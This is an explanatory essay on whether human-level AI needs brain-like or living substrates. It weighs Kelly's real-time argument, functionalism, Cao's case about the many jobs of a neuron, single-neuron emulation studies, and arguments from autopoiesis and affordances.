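# Does human-level AI need technology as complex as biology? The arguments, and the limits of analogies from physics

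## What the question asks

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, claims in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium) that very human-like thought has to run on "very human-like wet tissue". Others hold that an ordinary computer with the right program would be enough. The disagreement matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. If the strongest version of the biological view is right, engineers cannot reach AGI with chips and software, however good, and would have to make something closer to a living brain. If the other side is right, biology is one way to produce intelligence, and engineers can ignore it.

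People often describe the biological view as the claim that AGI needs technology "as complex as biology". That phrase is hard to define, partly because there is no agreed measure of complexity. Kelly himself remarks that we could not say whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747. So it helps to look first at what engineers have borrowed from the brain so far, then at what else they might have to borrow.

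A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse when enough of them arrive close together. The pulse travels to synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences the next, mostly by releasing chemicals. Synapses change in strength as an animal learns. An artificial neural network greatly simplifies this process. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple function: y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where b shifts the point at which the unit responds. Training adjusts the weights and the value of b for each unit. Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* traces the idea to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed in 1943 that circuits of such simplified neurons can carry out logical operations. For example, a unit with two inputs of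 weight 1 and a threshold of 2 fires only when both inputs are on, which makes it an AND gate. With a threshold of 1, it is an OR gate. The formula leaves out the cell's chemistry, metabolism and constant self-repair.

### Four claims under one phrase

Someone who says that AGI must be as complex as biology could mean any of these:

1. Only living matter will do.
2. Any material will do, so long as the machine copies the brain's fine organisation.
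3. The machine must match the brain in some quantity: its number of components, the amount of computation it does, or its energy efficiency.
4. The machine will be as hard to design or to understand as an organism.

These are claims about matter, organisation, quantity and difficulty, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the other three.

A biologist who thinks metabolism is the missing ingredient might accept the claim about matter but none of the others on the list. She might expect an engineered culture of living cells to be enough, even if it had far fewer cells than a brain, was wired unlike any brain, and was simpler to design than any natural animal.

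Supporters of brain emulation want to scan a brain and reproduce its wiring on chips. On this view, the copy needs no living matter. It also need not match the brain's speed or power use, so it could run a thousand times slower and draw as much power as a small town. People could make the copy without understanding how the brain works, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language they can't read.

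The claim about quantity suits an engineer who thinks that scale is what counts. He expects general intelligence once a machine performs as many operations a second as a brain does, in whatever arrangement training happens to find, and he doubts that anybody will need to design the arrangement at all. (The three quantities in that claim also come apart. A machine could do as much computation as a brain and be hopelessly less efficient with energy.)

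A programmer might believe that a general intelligence would resemble biology only in its difficulty. She might think a laptop could run one that works nothing like a brain, but that the program would be as tangled as a genome and take as long to figure out.

The separation matters because a single result can refute one claim without affecting another. A silicon machine that matched people at every intellectual task would refute the claim about matter, at least for intelligence. But it would not be evidence against the claim about difficulty if its makers had spent decades on it and still could not explain how it worked.

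Even the claim about matter is hard to define. Seth defends a version of it for consciousness. He thinks only living systems are conscious, though he allows that life need not be carbon-based. Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If Kleiner is right, a non-living machine could have those properties, and the claim about matter becomes a claim about organisation.

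### Functionalism and what counts as the same function

Those who reject the claim about matter usually rely on functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is its role in the system it belongs to, not its internal constitution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by contrasting diamonds with mousetraps. A diamond has to be carbon in a particular lattice, so cubic zirconia would not be a diamond even if it were equally hard and clear. A mousetrap only has to catch mice, and functionalists think mental states are likewise defined by what they do.

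The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, gave the idea a more exact form. He described an organism by a "machine table", which lists, for every combination of internal state and sensory input, the probability of each next state and each movement. The table identifies the states only by these transitions. A turnstile, for example, has two states, and "locked" is just the name of the one in which a push does nothing and a coin switches the turnstile to the other. A turnstile with steel ratchets and one with an electronic latch could both fit this table. Putnam hypothesized that being in pain is a state of this sort, belonging to the whole organism. He conceded that everything has some machine table under some description, so the hypothesis has content only once somebody specifies which kind of table a creature in pain must have. He acknowledged that nobody had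 yet done this.

Putnam's main argument rests on multiple realizability, the claim that the same kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument two premises. The first is that all mental kinds can occur in distinct physical kinds, and the second is that a mental kind that can do so is not identical to any one physical kind. It follows that no mental kind is identical to any physical kind. The argument is valid, but the first premise needs support, which Putnam gave by comparing animals. If a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry, and the physical state behind their hunger differs, then hunger is not a particular physical state of the brain. He thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a more anatomical example, which is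 that humans rely on the hippocampus for memory while bees rely on very different structures called mushroom bodies.

This is good evidence that a mind does not need a human brain, but much weaker evidence that it does not need living tissue, because every confirmed case is an animal. Even animals with very different brains share some of the same chemistry. The Stanford entry on multiple realizability reports John Bickle's point that one molecular signalling pathway helps consolidate memories in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice. Someone who believes that minds require living matter can therefore accept everything Putnam said about octopuses.

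Whether two systems "do the same thing" depends on grain, which is how finely one describes the function. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale accused defenders of multiple realizability of mixing grains: they describe mental states coarsely, so that an octopus and a person both count as hungry, but describe brains so finely that every difference between the two counts. Bechtel and Mundale argued that describing mental states and brains at the same grain reveals matching kinds of brain state across species. Eyes, too, can fairly be described coarsely or finely. Putnam called the eyes of octopuses and mammals "virtually identical" in physical structure, while Mark Couch listed differences in their pigments, retinas, ways of focusing and reaction times.

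In a similar case, experimenters redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see to some extent, which seems to show two kinds of tissue performing the same function. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sceptics point out that the animals saw much worse than normal ferrets, and that the hearing area had developed some of the anatomy of a visual area. So it is unclear whether the function was the same and whether the tissue was different.

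For AGI, most of the argument is about the grain, or level of detail, at which function is described, so calling oneself a functionalist settles very little without specifying the grain. At the coarsest grain, only behaviour counts, and anything that performs like a person has the right function. If the description goes down to individual synapses, functionalism becomes the claim about organisation. If it goes down to molecules, only a brain will fit, and a functionalist and a believer in living matter agree about what to build.

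### What universality promises

The claim that a computer could supply the right organisation goes beyond functionalism. People usually support it by appealing to universality, the ability of a computer to run any program given enough time and memory. Alan Turing described a universal machine in 1936. It stores a description of any other computing machine as a list of instructions and then follows the list. Turing and Alonzo Church had each arrived at what is now called the Church-Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. A method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, finishes in finitely many steps, and requires nothing beyond what a clerk could do with pencil and paper and no insight.

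The Church-Turing thesis is about what a human clerk can calculate by rote. People often take it to say that a computer can simulate anything, including a brain, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) firmly rejects that reading. The Deutsch-Wolfram thesis is the separate claim that a computer can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. Whether it is true depends on the laws of physics and remains an open question. Anyone who argues "the brain is physical, so by Church and Turing a computer can simulate it" has left out this second thesis, which the argument needs.

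The assumption of unlimited time and memory matters just as much in practice. The same entry gives the truth-table test, which checks whether a logical formula is always true by going through every case. The method is effective, but with 300 variables it needs 2³⁰⁰ rows, about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proposed an "extended" version of the thesis that covers speed. In this version, if a device solves a problem of size n in time T(n), a Turing machine solves it in time T(n) raised to some fixed power k. This is a conjecture about the physical world, and quantum computers may falsify it. Even if it holds, it allows large slowdowns. With k = 2, a job of a million steps becomes a job of a million million. At a billion steps a second, the first takes a thousandth of a second and the second about 17 minutes. A mind that took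 17 minutes to notice an oncoming car would compute the right function too late to be useful. Kelly's argument starts from this gap between what is possible in principle and what is possible in real time.

### Human-level, human-like and conscious

Human-level AI would perform as well as people, and human-like AI would do so by the same inner processes. Kelly's sentence about wet tissue is a claim about human-like thought, and he expects large silicon systems to produce complex minds unlike ours. A silicon machine that equalled people at every task would therefore not refute his sentence, though readers often take it as a prediction that no such machine will be built.

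Definitions of AGI differ in how closely they tie it to humans. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) collects several. Google DeepMind's requires a system to be at least as capable as humans "at most cognitive tasks", which sets a level of performance and leaves out physical work. Susan Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. This is more demanding, but it still concerns behaviour and leaves the inner processes open. Ben Goertzel treats general intelligence as an abstract notion that is not inherently tied to human traits.

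Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange", meaning far better than people at some things, worse at others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make. They argue that a bizarre mistake shows that a system is unlike us, but does not by itself show that it is less intelligent. High scores on an IQ test are also weak evidence that a machine is intelligent, because if such tests track wider abilities in humans, they do so for reasons that may not apply to machines. They also doubt that one scale could rank all minds, because any weighting of tasks would be arbitrary. That is a real problem for "human-level" as a precise threshold, but less of one if a machine does as well as people at nearly every task on anybody's list.

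Consciousness is a separate matter from both. Seth treats intelligence as what a system can do, and borrows Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Consciousness is about whether it feels like anything to be the system. Turing (1950) set the pattern for keeping the two apart in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He replaced "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to work out which is which. The game measures performance, by whether the interrogator is wrong as often when a machine takes one player's part as when both players are human. Turing did not deny that consciousness was mysterious, but he thought his question could be answered without solving the mystery.

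Integrated information theory gives the sharpest reason why performance might not settle whether a system is conscious. The theory ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts affect one another, which it measures with a quantity called Φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three small systems, each with three on-off units and so eight overall states. Under the rules, which *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces, a system stays in its current state while the input is off and moves one state along a fixed cycle when the input is on. All three systems give the same outputs and pass through the same sequence of overall states, but their units are connected differently, and by the theory's measure they also differ in consciousness. By the same reasoning, a digital computer running an AGI program could do everything a person does and experience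 nothing, or nothing much like what a person experiences.

Whether or not one accepts the theory, exam results are the wrong evidence for deciding whether a machine is conscious. Critics complain that no test of behaviour could tell the three systems apart, so the theory's claims about them look untestable. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) answers that such theories should be judged by how well they explain consciousness in humans, and that more sophisticated AI will not settle the matter. Conversely, an octopus may well feel pain, but that is no sign that it could learn algebra.

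Seth adds, however, that intelligence and consciousness may be distinct in principle and still depend on each other in practice, if some kinds of intelligent behaviour turn out to require consciousness. Success at those tasks would then be evidence of experience. But someone would first have to show that the tasks require consciousness, without assuming it from the human case.

### Laws that bind a machine and comparisons that do not

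Both sides of the dispute appeal to physics, sometimes by citing a law that constrains the machine itself and sometimes by analogy. For example, no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a processor running at three billion cycles a second cannot send a signal further than 10 centimetres within one cycle. This limit applies to silicon, neurons and anything else, so an argument based on it doesn't depend on an analogy. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy used a constraint of this kind. He assumed a smallest size for components and a greatest speed for signals, along with some other general conditions, and argued that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of every discrete, deterministic mechanism. Whether his result covers brains depends on whether brains are discrete and deterministic.

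An analogy only compares the machine with something else. Kelly argues that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, so intelligence is probably finite too. No law connects temperature with intelligence, so the comparison supports his conclusion only if intelligence shares whatever makes temperature finite. Kelly gives no reason to think it does, and he weakens the comparison by insisting in the same essay that intelligence is not a single quantity like temperature. His conclusion may still be true, but a constraint on memory or energy would support it better.

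Temperature has a more solid use in this debate as a counterexample to the rule that whatever takes several physical forms cannot be reduced to physics. Some philosophers relied on that rule when they inferred that mental states are irreducible because they can occur in physically different systems. Temperature takes different physical forms in a gas, a solid and a plasma, and physicists reduce it successfully in each. This one case is enough to defeat the rule, even if temperature and thought have nothing else in common.

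## Whether the brain's work dictates what it must be made of

### Kelly's argument from real time

In The Technium, Kelly argues that very human-like thought needs very human-like wet tissue. He starts from the fact that universality ignores limits on time and memory, which real thinkers face. He infers that two computing systems on very different platforms won't be equivalent in real time, so equivalent thinking needs an equivalent substrate, meaning the same kind of physical material and components.

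The weak point in Kelly's argument is the phrase "equivalent in real time". If it means running at exactly the same speed, Kelly is right that different platforms are rarely equivalent, but this hardly matters, because a machine that finishes early can wait. If it means meeting the same deadlines, a different material fails only when the emulation takes too long, which depends on how much extra computation it needs. Kelly doesn't estimate this.

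Suppose, as a made-up example, that a brain circuit moves to a new state every thousandth of a second. Suppose also that a computer has enough processors to simulate the whole circuit at once, and that each processor takes a billion steps a second. If the computer needs 1,000 steps to work out each new state, it takes a millionth of a second. It is then a thousand times faster than the circuit, even though it uses 1,000 steps for each change of state.

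Suppose instead that the number of steps doubles with every extra part in the circuit, so that n parts need 2ⁿ steps:

| Parts in the circuit | Steps for each new state | Time the computer takes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 20 | about a million | a thousandth of a second |
| 30 | about a billion | 1 second |
| 60 | about 10¹⁸ | about 37 years |

The computer keeps pace up to 20 parts and is a thousand times too slow at 30. Hardware a thousand times faster would only raise the limit to 30 parts. If the work of emulating a brain grew this fast, Kelly would be right in practice, and only something built like a brain could keep up with one. But he gives no reason to think it does. The usual way of simulating neurons is to update each neuron and synapse in turn, so twice as many synapses take only about twice as much work.

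A more serious worry is that the fixed factor might be enormous. The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, points to the massive amount of computation needed to simulate less than a thousandth of a second of a single interaction between two proteins. If the computer in the example needed a trillion steps for each new state instead of a thousand, it would take about 17 minutes to simulate every thousandth of a second of brain activity. So Kelly's argument might succeed if an emulation had to track every protein, but it is much weaker if tracking the neurons' pulses is enough.

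All of this concerns emulation. A machine that solves the same problems another way doesn't have to reproduce the brain's steps, and Kelly accepts that such machines could be very capable. His weaker claim, that the material influences what kinds of thinking a system does well in real time, is easier to defend. Cao quotes the vision scientist David Marr making a similar point in 1982. An ordinary computer has about as many connections as logic gates, while a brain has roughly 10,000 times as many connections as nerve cells. Methods that do many things at once therefore suit brains, while a computer often does better to carry out the same operations one after another. This is a good reason to expect silicon minds to differ from ours, but not to expect them to be less able.

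### Cao's argument from the many jobs of a neuron

Cao has a better argument than Kelly's, because she identifies the features of brain tissue that other materials might fail to reproduce. Her target is Putnam's bet that very different physical systems can share mental states. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. What a thing has to do limits the materials that can do it, and every further job narrows the choice.
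2. Brain cells have many jobs besides firing, and the same molecules often do several of them at once.
3. So far fewer materials can do a brain's work than the usual examples suggest, and perhaps only brain-like ones can.

The usual examples, such as the mousetrap, have a single job. If a mousetrap also had to be edible and survive a winter outdoors, its designer would have far fewer materials to choose from. Cao gives the example of a green brain. The brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, so a green brain is logically possible, but plausibly no set of green materials could duplicate everything else the brain does. Cao's argument is about what the laws of nature allow, and the chemistry of the available materials probably rules out a green brain.

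She has plenty of evidence that neurons do more than fire. They release nitric oxide, a gas that spreads to nearby cells without needing a synapse. Glia, the brain's other main family of cells, don't just support the neurons. The star-shaped glia known as astrocytes help to regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including the startle response. Neurons also modify themselves as they work, which changes how they will respond to the next input. Even the energy supply is part of the signalling. ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, also acts as a messenger between them. Cao thinks that evolution has left the brain's metabolism and its information processing impossible to pull apart. (It is a further claim that an intelligent system has to keep itself alive.)

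Neurons also behave differently when experimenters remove them from their surroundings. Cao notes that neurons in a dish develop unusual sets of receptors, the molecules that detect chemical signals. Neurons in slices of brain tissue often fall into rhythms that rarely occur in a living animal. So a neuron's function depends on its surroundings.

The biology is sound, but a long list of jobs does not establish the conclusion. Even if most materials would fail at these jobs, more than one might succeed. Some of the jobs may also be easy for something else to do. For example, nitric oxide matters because it changes how cells respond, and a program could represent it as a number that spreads to neighbouring units and fades. Whether that number does the same job as the gas depends on how much detail one includes in describing the job.

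### Replacing neurons one at a time

Defenders of silicon minds often imagine surgeons replacing a person's neurons with chips, one by one. In the version the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described in 1980, each chip has the same input-output function as the cell it replaces. He thought that you would in all likelihood "keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing now". The philosopher David Chalmers uses the procedure to argue about consciousness. As SelfAwarePatterns' *Can consciousness be simulated?* (2022) explains, it seems implausible that experience would vanish with the first neuron, the last one, or any one in between. It might fade gradually, but the person's behaviour would stay the same, so they would go on describing vivid colours while their experience of them faded.

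Cao leaves consciousness aside and asks whether a chip could have the same input-output function as a neuron. Cao counts a neuron's changes to itself as part of its output, because they affect what it does later, so the chip would have to do more than turn incoming pulses into outgoing ones. It would also have to release nitric oxide and respond to it, exchange signals with glia, and do all of this at the right speed. It also isn't clear what the surgeon should replace. Sometimes the unit that matters is a single dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, because a dendrite can pass on signals locally without affecting the rest of the cell. A device that did all of this would need much of a cell's chemistry.

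Cao allows that an emulation lasting only a few hundred milliseconds might not need plasticity, the ability of neurons and synapses to change with use. A longer emulation would need it, because learning and memory depend on plasticity and the brain may also need it to stay stable.

But a chip needs to release real nitric oxide only to affect the remaining living neurons. When its neighbours are chips too, they can send each other a number that represents the gas's concentration. Once every neuron had been replaced, only the brain's connections to the rest of the body would need chemistry. So Cao's argument shows that gradual replacement would be far harder than it sounds, but it doesn't rule out a completely artificial brain.

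If numbers can stand for chemicals, functionalism may become too easy to satisfy. With a clever enough scheme for assigning meanings to physical states, almost anything could count as having the right organisation. Cao raises this problem but suggests that a fairly simple translation between the environment and the system's inputs, and between its outputs and behaviour, might solve it. A robot with cameras and motors seems to meet that condition.

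### Imitating a single neuron

Neuroscientists have measured how hard it is to reproduce one part of a neuron's job, turning incoming pulses into outgoing ones. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (David Beniaguev, 2023) includes an experiment that Beniaguev published with Idan Segev and Michael London in 2021. They started with an existing computer model of a pyramidal neuron, a large cell from the outer layer of a rat's brain. The model represents the cell's branching shape and its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the membrane. The researchers gave the model random input for more than 200 hours of simulated time and recorded when it fired. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict, from the same input, whether it would fire in each millisecond.

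Their main example was a network with seven layers that used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It scored 0.9911 on a standard measure of accuracy, so if you picked one moment when the model neuron fired and one when it didn't, the network would give the first a higher probability of containing a pulse about 99 times out of 100. It also did well on clustered and synchronised inputs unlike those in its training. Various networks with five to eight layers met the team's standard for a good match. One hidden unit was enough to match a much simpler textbook model of a neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. So one biological neuron does considerably more than one unit of an artificial network, even if we consider only its pulses.

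The team traced most of the difference to NMDA receptors. These sit at synapses and respond to a chemical signal, but the current they let through also depends on the local voltage. This makes the effect of one synapse depend on activity at neighbouring synapses, and the effect lasts for tens of milliseconds. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model and adjusted the input to keep its average firing rate the same, a network with a single hidden layer could match it. The shape of the cell mattered too. The neuron became easier to imitate as the researchers confined its synapses to smaller parts of the dendritic tree.

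This partly supports Cao, because it shows that one kind of molecule can change what a cell computes. But the network that reproduced the effect uses weights instead of receptors to produce the same pattern of firing, so this particular effect can be achieved without the chemicals.

Beniaguev points out that five to eight layers is only an upper bound on the size of network needed to match a neuron, since training may have failed to find a smaller network that would do as well. He suspected the bound was fairly tight, but it turned out to be very loose. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated cell to the same standard with a different design. Their artificial neuron has a small set of memory values that fade at different rates, and a network with one hidden layer updates these values from the latest input and their previous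 state. The original network had about 10 million adjustable numbers. The new design needed about 53,000, and a version that first added up inputs from neighbouring synapses needed about 8,000.

That is a more than thousandfold reduction, and it came entirely from a better design. Part of the reduction relied on knowing which synapses were neighbours on the real cell's branches, and the smaller version did worse without this information. Biology helped show what to compute, but the computation still ran on an ordinary digital machine.

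The experiment also bears on Kelly's worry about slowdown. Beniaguev's network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it imitated. His team didn't make a thorough comparison, and some of the gain came from using graphics chips, but describing the neuron in terms of pulses instead of ion channels clearly made it much faster to emulate. Anyone who argues for wet tissue on the grounds that emulation is too slow has to show that an emulation can't use a pulse-level description.

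These results have a large gap because all the studies imitated a simulated neuron, which didn't learn, had no glia around it and released no nitric oxide. A network could match it perfectly and still leave out most of the jobs on Cao's list. The results also don't give a total for the whole brain, which requires separate estimates.

Even if neurons are complicated, an intelligent machine might do as well with a larger number of simple units. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler and colleagues tested their artificial neuron on Pathfinder-X, a task in which a system reads an image of about 16,000 pixels as one long sequence and decides whether a path connects two dots. One of their neurons got 77% right, while a standard transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, failed to learn the task. Two other designs, which were not models of neurons, got 88% and 98%, though with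 about six times as many adjustable numbers. The paper therefore gives some evidence that copying biology helps, but none that it is required.

Researchers can also study this trade-off in networks of such neurons. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) varies the number of memory units inside each neuron while keeping the number of neurons fixed, then varies the number of neurons while keeping the memory units in each fixed. It reports that the value of wiring neurons to match the layout of their sensory input depends on how complex each neuron is. This suggests that complexity inside cells and organisation between them have to be studied together, and that counting neurons isn't enough to predict how capable a network will be.

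### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue that the brain computes, but in a way that depends on its material. In Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026), they present this view, biological computationalism, as a third path between functionalism about consciousness and the kind of biological view Seth defends.

Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* summarises the view in two claims. The first is that the brain's processing is "scale-inseparable". A programmer can ignore a chip's voltages, and the same program will run on a new chip with different transistors. Milinkovic and Aru think that nobody can separate a brain into levels like this, because its processes at different scales work as one, which helps the brain save energy. The second claim is that the brain's fluid medium computes with continuously varying quantities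 as well as discrete events.

Beniaguev, by contrast, suspects that evolution, like engineering, favours firm boundaries between levels, because it can then improve one part without redesigning the rest. One of his examples is the nerve pulse, an all-or-nothing signal that lets very different neurons work together, much as a standard plug lets different appliances use the same socket. He admits that this intuition is loosely grounded. His experiment is some evidence for it, since he could discard the ion channels and keep the pulses, but the model he used already left out most of the interactions that Milinkovic and Aru have in mind.

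Digital computers handle continuous quantities by rounding them. The detailed neuron model, for example, is a set of equations for continuously changing voltages, which a digital computer solves in small steps. Rounding would limit what a machine could do only if some ability depended on differences too small for the machine to represent. The case for biology would be stronger if someone could name such an ability.

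Milinkovic and Aru are trying to explain consciousness, not intelligence. Milinkovic told The Brighter Side of News, in *Scientists rethink consciousness in the age of intelligent machines*, that scaling up current AI would not make it conscious, because scaling "improves performance, not structure". He thinks synthetic consciousness, if it is possible at all, will require new kinds of hardware. So if biological computationalism is right, AGI might still be possible on ordinary chips, but it would not be conscious.

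SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) reports an objection it attributes to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau: why should this be true of consciousness when it isn't true of other things the body does, such as controlling movement? The brain has the same fluids and the same interactions across scales when it moves an arm, yet robots move their arms under digital control. Milinkovic and Aru could answer that movement is something a system does, whereas consciousness is not. That may be a good answer, but it groups intelligence with movement, as something a system does.

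### The same mental state or the same ability

Whether Cao's list of jobs makes biology necessary for AGI depends on what the machine has to share with us. If we follow Bechtel and Mundale in describing mental states and brains at the same level of detail, and choose a fine level, then a machine without the brain's chemistry lacks our mental states, and biology is probably necessary for having them. But as Cao reports their view, an octopus's pain also differs from a human's at that level. Two people's brains differ in fine detail too, so a strict enough standard would mean that they never shared a mental state.

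Describing the brain at a coarse grain has the opposite result. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) uses the example of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that people use for planning and self-control. No computer has one if we define it by its anatomy, but a silicon circuit could be one if we define it purely by what it does. Defining brains by function therefore preserves the link between minds and brains only by counting anything with the right function as a brain.

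The definition of AGI mostly settles this question, because it requires human-level performance, which is a coarse description. A chess program can give its move on a screen, in speech or by moving a piece. Cao argues that people who infer from this that thinking itself must be possible in many materials confuse the outputs of a process with the process. She is right, and her point matters for whether a machine thinks as we do. But the program can beat a human player whether or not it thinks that way. Biology could therefore be necessary for having the same mental states, if those depend on the fine detail of what the brain does, without being necessary for the same competence.

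A defender of biology could still argue that no other process would produce the same outputs across the full range of human tasks. This may be true, but a list of the brain's chemicals isn't enough to support a claim about abilities. The defender would also need to name something people can do and explain why a system without those chemicals couldn't do it.

Cells constantly replace their molecules, yet people keep skills such as long division, which is also a reason to doubt that competence depends on the finest details. Cao discusses a version of this point by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who notes that living systems keep their functions through constant disturbance. The patterns that matter may therefore not appear in the most detailed description. Chirimuuta also thinks that living material could be crucial to how a brain works even if other materials could perform the same functions.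 Cao is less sure that there are useful middle-level descriptions that other materials could satisfy.

No agreed definition of consciousness settles which level of description matters. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness by the level each treats as critical, from outward behaviour to the relation between an organism and its environment. They treat claims about material as limits on what can have the right organisation at a given level. When they varied the weight given to each level and the reading of the evidence, the credence that current language models are conscious ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, a much wider range than one would get by asking whether the same models can do long division. They warn that the range shows how much the assumptions matter and is not an estimate of the real probability.

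Bechtel and Mundale argued that if minds could run on many materials, brain research wouldn't help us understand them. Since it clearly does help, they concluded that minds can't run on many materials. McGrath and Russin reject the first premise. Someone who didn't know the rules of chess could learn a lot by noticing that the front-row pieces all have the same shape, even though people can play chess with coconuts. In the same way, engineers can learn from neurons how to build a machine, even if they build it from something else.

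Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter for them. She mentions artificial networks that model human vision and hearing well. Her doubts are about reproducing the whole collection of states and processes that make up a mind in everyday life. AGI falls somewhere between the two. Each task on a test may be narrow, but a person also learns continually, adapts to new surroundings and stays reasonably stable for decades. Self-modification and glia look most important for these abilities. If silicon systems kept failing at them while matching people at everything else, that would be evidence that Cao's argument applies to intelligence as well as to sameness of mental states.

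## Whether general intelligence needs a living body

Cao's doubts are about the chemistry of brain cells. Several biologists and philosophers set a more basic requirement, that an intelligent system must keep itself alive, or at least maintain itself as living things do. They argue that otherwise nothing matters to the system, and it can't tell what in its surroundings is worth noticing.

### What a bacterium has at stake

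Their argument rests on autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continually produces its own parts and boundary. A bacterium uses food to build proteins, fats and DNA. The proteins fold into working shapes only because the fluid inside the cell has the right chemistry, and the fluid keeps that chemistry because the membrane controls what enters and leaves. The membrane itself consists of fats and proteins that the cell has built. If any of these processes stops for long, the others fail too and the bacterium dies.

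Things can therefore go well or badly for a bacterium, and it acts accordingly, swimming towards sugar and away from poisons. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that this is where goals come from. Nobody has to give a bacterium the goal of staying alive, whereas a program's goals come from the people who wrote or trained it. The program also does no work to stay in existence. Someone can store it, erase it and reload it, and it will run as well as before.

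Some non-living things also keep themselves going for a while. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) borrows a comparison from the philosopher Mark Bickhard. A candle flame sustains its own burning but can't do anything different when conditions change, whereas a bacterium can sense a change in its surroundings and turn.

Jaeger thinks the difference between living and non-living matter is "one of organization rather than composition". His claim is therefore strictly about organisation, although people often count him among those who think general intelligence requires living matter. But he means the organisation of a whole self-producing cell, so a perfect copy of a brain's wiring on a chip wouldn't satisfy him. He predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

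### An object without a list of uses

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) gives the fullest version of the argument against AGI on computers. The argument is based on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a creature with a goal. For example, a step is an opportunity to climb, and a locked door is an obstacle to getting in.

A screwdriver is made for turning screws, but people also use it to open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. Tied to a string, it would make a plumb line. These uses depend on different properties, since a wedge must be thick and stiff while a plumb line needs only weight. Someone who knew every use so far could not deduce the next one or be sure the list was complete. Roli and colleagues claim only that nobody can state all the uses in advance, not that there are infinitely many.

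Their argument then runs roughly like this:

1. General intelligence requires the ability to find and use new affordances, as people do when they improvise.
2. Nobody can list all affordances in advance, and one use of an object doesn't follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm can work only with the objects, properties and rules that its makers gave it, explicitly or implicitly.
4. So an algorithm can't find new affordances, and no algorithm can have general intelligence.

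Roli and colleagues illustrate the limits of algorithms with a planning program whose data include the fact that an engine block can serve as a paperweight. The program can deduce that the block will also crack coconuts, but only if someone has entered the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues compare the program's world to a box of LEGO bricks, which fit together in an enormous number of ways, all determined by the bricks' shapes. If a child also has sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can say in advance what the pieces are.

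They argue that a robot with sensors does no better. Suppose it has to open a coconut using only the engine block. It might bump into the block and register a hard, sharp corner, but it has no way to determine that the corner is worth remembering and that the block's sliding to the left is not. If the solution takes several steps, and no single step looks like progress, the robot can reach it only by "blind luck".

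The claim about screwdrivers is hard to dispute. People also need to improvise, so a machine that could never improvise would fall short of AGI on almost any definition. Most of the dispute is about what algorithms can do.

### What a trained network has fixed in advance

Computers use a fixed set of symbols, but this doesn't limit them to a fixed list of ideas. With 26 letters and a space, one can write about 10²⁸⁶ different strings of 200 characters. They include a description of every use of a screwdriver that can be described in that length, including uses nobody has thought of yet. All of these strings became possible once the alphabet existed, yet people still write down new ideas with it. Roli and colleagues would call this mere combination. But the hard part, for a person or a machine, is to find the few strings that describe something useful, and a fixed alphabet doesn't make that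 impossible.

Roli and colleagues also say that all algorithms operate deductively. This is true of their individual steps, since each follows from the program and the current state of the machine, but an algorithm's conclusions need not be deductions from facts it already had. A spam filter follows strict rules at every step, but its verdict that a message is spam is a guess based on past examples and may be wrong.

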